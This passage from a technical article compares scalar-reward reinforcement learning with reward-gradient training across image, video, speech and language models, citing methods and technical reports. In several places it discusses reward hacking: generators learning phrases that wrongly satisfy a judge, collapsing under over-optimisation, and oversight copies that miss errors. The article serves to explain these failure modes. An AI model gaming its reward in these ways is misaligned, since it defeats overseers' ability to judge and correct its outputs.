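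With three tokens, b = (2, 1, 0) and τ = 1, the tokens' shares of a reward of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Summing the shares from each token onwards gives 1, 0.33 and 0.09. No derivative passes from the judge to the generator, so the method avoids differentiating through a discrete choice. The judge also doesn't need to share the generator's vocabulary, and a Llama judge trained a Qwen model nearly as well as a copy of the Qwen model did.

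However, the division of credit is only approximate. In the example, the last token receives a credit of only 0.09, even if a different last word would have made the judge output "False" and eliminated the whole reward. The update is therefore no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the judge's reward. When an answer fails a criterion, the method also doesn't show which words caused the failure.

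Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on four sets of medical and science questions, and had two larger models grade the answers. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons. It also beat RuscaRL, a stronger method that also rewards whole answers, in 20 of them. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the smallest model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 with GRPO, 40.7 with RuscaRL and 44.5 with Grad2Reward. On two medical datasets, GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same performance. Using a judge with 30 billion parameters raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9, so the gain did not depend on a stronger judge.

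The results depended heavily on the formula for the shares. Using only the length of each gradient gave 38.0 or 38.7 on HealthBench, depending on how length was measured. Both scores are slightly below GRPO's 39.5 in the main results. The paper presents them as an improvement over GRPO, but the GRPO scores in that comparison are identical to the untrained model's.

Better credit assignment does not correct the judge's mistakes. If a phrase causes the judge to wrongly mark a criterion as met, the answer still receives the full reward, and a large share may go to that phrase. The generator could then learn to repeat the phrase sooner than if the credit were spread evenly. The outside graders' scores suggest that this did not cancel the benefits in these experiments, although graders that are language models may share some of the judge's faults.

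## When is a scalar reward the better choice, and what do current systems use?

Scalar-reward RL is the natural choice when the reward has no derivative, when the trainer can't obtain the derivative, or when computing it takes more resources than generating extra samples. Otherwise, training with the reward gradient can often achieve the same improvement from fewer samples.

### Graders that count or check

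RL can train on rewards that have no useful derivative, such as the number of horses an object detector finds in a picture, or text-recognition accuracy, which changes only when the recogniser reads a letter differently. Xue and colleagues used Advantage Weighted Matching to reach 98% on GenEval's object checks with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 98.6% text accuracy with FLUX. RL can also combine such rewards with smooth ratings, because it needs only a number from each. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) presents an image generator whose GRPO advantage combines text-recognition accuracy with ratings of aesthetics, instruction following and reasoning.

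One wrong character can make a program or proof fail. Unit tests run a program on known inputs and check which results are correct, while a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof both used RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned partly from programs that a compiler ran against test cases, and AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had checked.

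A pass-or-fail grader teaches RL nothing when every output in a group gets the same result. If the generator passes with probability p, the chance that a group of K outputs contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With K = 8, this probability is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01. Developers therefore select prompts on which rewards vary, even when the rewards are finely graded. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes generating several pictures per prompt with the original model and keeping only prompts with a large enough gap between the highest and lowest rewards. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a similar filter for an image generator trained with DiffusionNFT.

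Many hard checks have a smooth counterpart, such as the recogniser's log-probability in DiffRO, but its gradient may be too small or too large to be useful. The trainer also has to confirm that raising the smooth score improves results on the hard check.

### People and remote models

A person who compares two pictures gives a choice but no derivative. The researcher who did this for McAllister and colleagues took about 4.5 seconds per pair. At that speed, judging the 172,800 pictures from one of their 200-epoch runs in pairs would take 108 hours. Direct human grading is practical for a short final adjustment but slow for a long run.

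A model behind an interface also provides no gradient if it returns only text or a number. Xu and colleagues ran their graders as remote services while training the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. A background thread sent finished pictures to the services, so nearly all the waiting overlapped with image generation, and adding another grader barely slowed training. They had fine-tuned these graders themselves and could in principle have differentiated through them, but a developer who relies on another company's model usually can't.

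Written reasoning can also block the gradient. The graders are vision-language models that reason about a picture and rate it from 1 to 5. The reward is the average rating under the model's probabilities:

R = Σ_s s · p(s | x, c)

If a grader gives ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is the average rating, 4.2, which is a smooth function of the probabilities. But if the grader writes its reasoning before the rating, the picture also affects the rating through the words the grader chooses. Because words are discrete, they block that part of the derivative.

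*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the scorer answer whether one picture is better than another before it gives its reasons. Training uses the probability of "yes", which is differentiable. But the answer can't benefit from the reasoning, because the scorer writes it afterwards.

### Outputs that act before anyone judges them

A language model that runs a command has to wait for the computer's reply before it continues. Let a_k be the text the model writes in round k, o_k the reply, and h_k everything that came before. The log-probability of the whole exchange is

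log p = Σ_k log p_θ(a_k | h_k) + Σ_k log P(o_k | h_k, a_k)

P describes how the computer, website or robot responds. It doesn't depend on the generator's weights θ, so its terms disappear from the derivative:

d log p/dθ = Σ_k d log p_θ(a_k | h_k)/dθ

RL can therefore train on the exchange even when P is unknown. It changes the probabilities of the model's own words and treats the replies as given. The pathwise estimator would need the derivative of each reply with respect to the command before it. That derivative doesn't exist for a deleted file or a page of search results. OpenAI used RL to train its reasoning model o3 to use tools.

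The choice is less clear for physical tasks, because a differentiable simulator or a learned critic can provide an approximate gradient. RL also has a disadvantage in long exchanges, where it must assign credit to many actions from a single final reward.

### How large is too large?

Reward-gradient training has to store or recompute the scorer's activations, and the scorer usually shares hardware with the generator. Wu and colleagues nevertheless used ReFL with scorers of 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest scorer's weights take up 52 gigabytes, not counting activations. A frozen scorer needs no memory for weight gradients or optimiser averages.

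They report that larger scorers produced better images and less reward hacking. Part of their evidence for less hacking is that rewards stayed more varied late in training. This suggests that the generator had not collapsed to a few outputs, but it could also mean that training had optimised the generator less thoroughly against the larger scorer.

A scorer's size alone doesn't prevent a well-equipped developer from using its gradient, but a developer with one GPU may find a 7-billion-parameter scorer too large to differentiate through. With RL, the scorer can run on separate machines that receive the generator's outputs and return only scalar rewards.

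### What this means for oversight

An overseer decides which outputs are acceptable, and can be a person, a committee or a model that investigates before answering. RL can compute the advantage directly from the overseer's verdict. Reward-gradient training needs a differentiable substitute for that verdict, so when the overseer is a person, the trainer fits a network to past verdicts and uses that network's gradient to train the generator.

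This copy becomes outdated as the generator changes. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on a video generator, describes alternating between training the generator against reward models and updating those reward models. It reports that this allowed further improvement and was more stable than updating the reward models continuously.

The reviewer's standards can change too. If a reviewer who grades the training samples directly starts rejecting portraits with six-fingered hands, such portraits get lower rewards in the next batch. A learned score that imitates the reviewer needs new labelled examples before its gradient reflects the new rule. An existing score may help little in the meantime, since HPS barely detected such errors in Hong and colleagues' test.

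An overseer can also use information that isn't in the output, for example by running a program or checking whether a cited source exists. A copy given only the text has to predict the result, so it may score a broken program as highly as a working one. An outside auditor could also supply verdicts for RL without sharing its model's weights, whereas reward gradients would require either those weights or a service that returned derivatives.

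These advantages apply only when RL uses the overseer's own verdicts as the reward. Most RL on human preferences also relies on a learned copy of the overseer's judgment, because people are too slow to grade every sample, and that copy becomes outdated in the same way. Even with direct verdicts, RL reinforces mistakes that the overseer misses or finds persuasive. A copy is faster and more consistent than the overseer, and its developer can test it on a fixed set of examples before training the generator.

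### When the gradient is worth its cost

Reward gradients work best when the score is smooth, the sampling path is continuous and short, and each sample takes a lot of compute to generate. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes an image generator trained with DRaFT-K, a reward-gradient method, with K = 10, although the paper calls this stage "RL-based".

The learned score starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives a prompt and two images and gives the probability R that the first is better. During training, the generator makes the first image, and the second is a real picture for the same prompt. The loss is

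L = 1 − R + 0.02 · Σ_t |v_θ(x_t) − v_ref(x_t)|²

where v_θ and v_ref are the velocities predicted by the current model and the model before this stage. The second term is a KL penalty over the last ten steps.

Instead of asking people to rank images for the reward model, the team assumed that a real picture is better than one from the fine-tuned generator, which is better than one from the pretrained generator. The score therefore works much like a frozen GAN discriminator, pulling the generator towards the qualities of the chosen real pictures. In the team's tests, comparing with a real picture worked better than using absolute scores, comparing two generated images, or using the best of several generated images as the reference.

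This design needs a score that isn't too confident. If z is the scorer's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no", then

dR/dz = R · (1 − R)

The slope is 0.25 when R = 0.5 but 0.001 when R = 0.001. A scorer that rates the generated picture as almost certainly worse therefore gives almost no gradient, even though such a picture has the most room to improve. As the Kandinsky team trained its reward model longer, the scores on validation data bunched into a narrow spike. The team took this as a sign of overfitting and chose the version from step 1,300.

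ByteDance sped up Seedance's refiner, which turns a low-resolution video into a sharper one, so that it needed fewer network calls. It then used this shorter sampling path to train the refiner by reward maximisation. For the main video generator, ByteDance predicts the clean video directly, much as ReFL does for images, and maximises a combination of rewards for basic quality, motion and aesthetics.

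The Seedance team reports that this approach was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO and GRPO. It gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The comparison also dates from June 2025, a month after Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO appeared, and RL for image generators has become much faster since.

Reward gradients have an advantage when samples are slow to generate, as with video, because the generator can learn something from a single sample, whereas GRPO needs a group. On one H100 GPU, a Kandinsky 5.0 model takes 13 seconds to make a 1,024-by-1,024 image, while the largest video model takes 1,241 seconds to make a five-second clip at 768 by 1,280. Generating eight samples for one GRPO group would therefore take under two minutes for images and about 2.8 hours for videos.

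But video also makes the backward pass harder to fit into memory. Seedance had to fit the text encoder, generator, decoder, reward models and their activations into GPU memory together, so it moved some data to ordinary computer memory and recomputed some activations. RL can reduce its sampling time by training on rougher samples made with fewer denoising steps, as Flow-GRPO does. The better choice depends on whether sampling time or memory is the tighter limit.

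### What recent image and video systems use

Alibaba's Qwen-Image series has moved towards scalar-reward RL. For the first version, *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale training with DPO, followed by a small amount of GRPO for fine adjustments. The team chose DPO for the larger stage because it needs little compute and can use preferences collected in advance. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage with several reward models, and Xu and colleagues explain the GRPO-based method behind it.

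They found that training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. Training on a subset, mostly noisy early steps that determine layout, slowed the hacking. The Kandinsky team instead trained on only the last ten steps.

When Xu and colleagues used classifier-free guidance for both sampling and the training loss, the images collapsed. When they removed it from both, rewards rose but the model lost artistic styles and knowledge of well-known people. Using guidance only for sampling avoided both problems.

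They trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, then merged the two by distillation. The final model generates its own denoising paths and learns to match the appropriate teacher's velocity at each step:

Σ_n |v_student(x_n) − v_teacher(x_n)|²

This last stage needs no reward model. In public votes between anonymous images, the final model's Elo rating was 78 points above the base model's for generation and 93 points above it for editing. Under the usual Elo formula, these gaps correspond to expected win rates of about 61% and 63%. Xu and colleagues do not compare their method with reward gradients, but RL is easier to use when graders reason in words and run on remote machines.

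Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 with both reward gradients and reinforcement learning on scalar rewards. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent first used DPO to reduce distortions, then MixGRPO with several reward models to improve text alignment, realism and aesthetics. The last stage included SRPO, the reward-gradient method of Shen and colleagues, to reduce oversaturation, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture. Tencent also used ReDA, which pulled outputs towards a set of high-reward examples.

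In this order, RL handles the broad goals and a reward gradient handles much of the final realism. More than 100 professional evaluators compared the finished model with its predecessor on 1,000 prompts, and the finished model had a relative win rate of 14.1%. That result reflects a new architecture and all the training stages together, so it doesn't show how much RL or the reward gradient contributed.

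ByteDance's reports on Seedream, its image generator, are less specific. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) names a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but no algorithm, and it cites both reward-gradient and policy-gradient work. Developers use "RL" and "RLHF" for both ways of training, so the term doesn't show which one ByteDance used. According to ByteDance Seed's *Beyond Generation, It Understands Design*, the newer Seedream 5.0 Pro focuses on complex infographics. It may be trained differently. For video, *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) also describes RLHF, with several reward models for motion, visual and audio quality, but doesn't name the algorithm, so it is unclear whether ByteDance still uses the direct reward maximisation of Seedance 1.0.

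### Speech and language models

CosyVoice 3 uses reward gradients on speech tokens, but the newer Audio8-TTS uses only scalar rewards. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, which has 600 million parameters and imitates a voice from a short recording. The generator produces tokens, and a frozen decoder turns them into audio. Separate models score the audio, and no gradient passes through these scorers.

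The first GRPO stage uses

reward = 0.7 · (1 − WER/2) + 0.3 · (SIM/0.85)

where WER is the word error rate, SIM measures similarity to the target voice, and each bracket is limited to the range from 0 to 1. WER is a count of mistakes, so it has no useful derivative.

The second stage adds a learned critic that compares the speech with a human recording of the same sentence. The critic has only about 3 million trainable parameters, on top of a frozen network with 316 million, so its size was not an obstacle to using gradients. But Cai and colleagues would have had to propagate the gradient back through the audio decoder and the discrete tokens.

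The critic had learned to assign low scores to speech with shortened pauses, so optimizing for its score could make the generator's recordings too long. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for implausible duration from the advantage. They report that the second stage made speech more natural and closer to the target voice without increasing word errors.

Scalar-reward RL is standard for large language models. Cai and colleagues describe GRPO as a common method for training them after pretraining. Højmark and colleagues (2026) examined successive stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3. *Think Twice* (2025) uses GRPO, with one final reward per output, to train a language model that grades other models' answers.

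Language models often meet several of the conditions that favor RL. Their tokens are discrete, tests or other programs grade many of their tasks, and tool use puts computers and websites between an action and its reward. GRADE showed that reward gradients can work on short texts with a compatible classifier, but that setup avoids most of these obstacles to using gradients.

### Which way suits which task

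The table gives a starting point for choosing. A strong reason in one row can outweigh several weaker ones in others.

| Situation | Usually favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A detector counts objects, or tests check a program | Scalar-reward RL | The result has no useful derivative |
| A person or another company's model grades the output | Scalar-reward RL | The trainer receives only the verdict |
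| The output uses tools or acts in the world before grading | Scalar-reward RL | The update needs no derivative of the environment |
| The overseer's standards change often | Scalar-reward RL with direct verdicts | New standards affect the next batch without refitting a copy |
| A smooth learned score rates images from a diffusion model | Reward gradients | One picture shows how each colour value affects the score |
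| The generator needs only a few denoising steps | Reward gradients | The backward chain is short and takes less memory |
| Samples are slow to make, and the scorer fits in memory | Reward gradients | Each sample gives more information about how to improve |
| Some goals have smooth scores and others only counts or verdicts | Both, in separate stages | Each goal can use the signal available for it |
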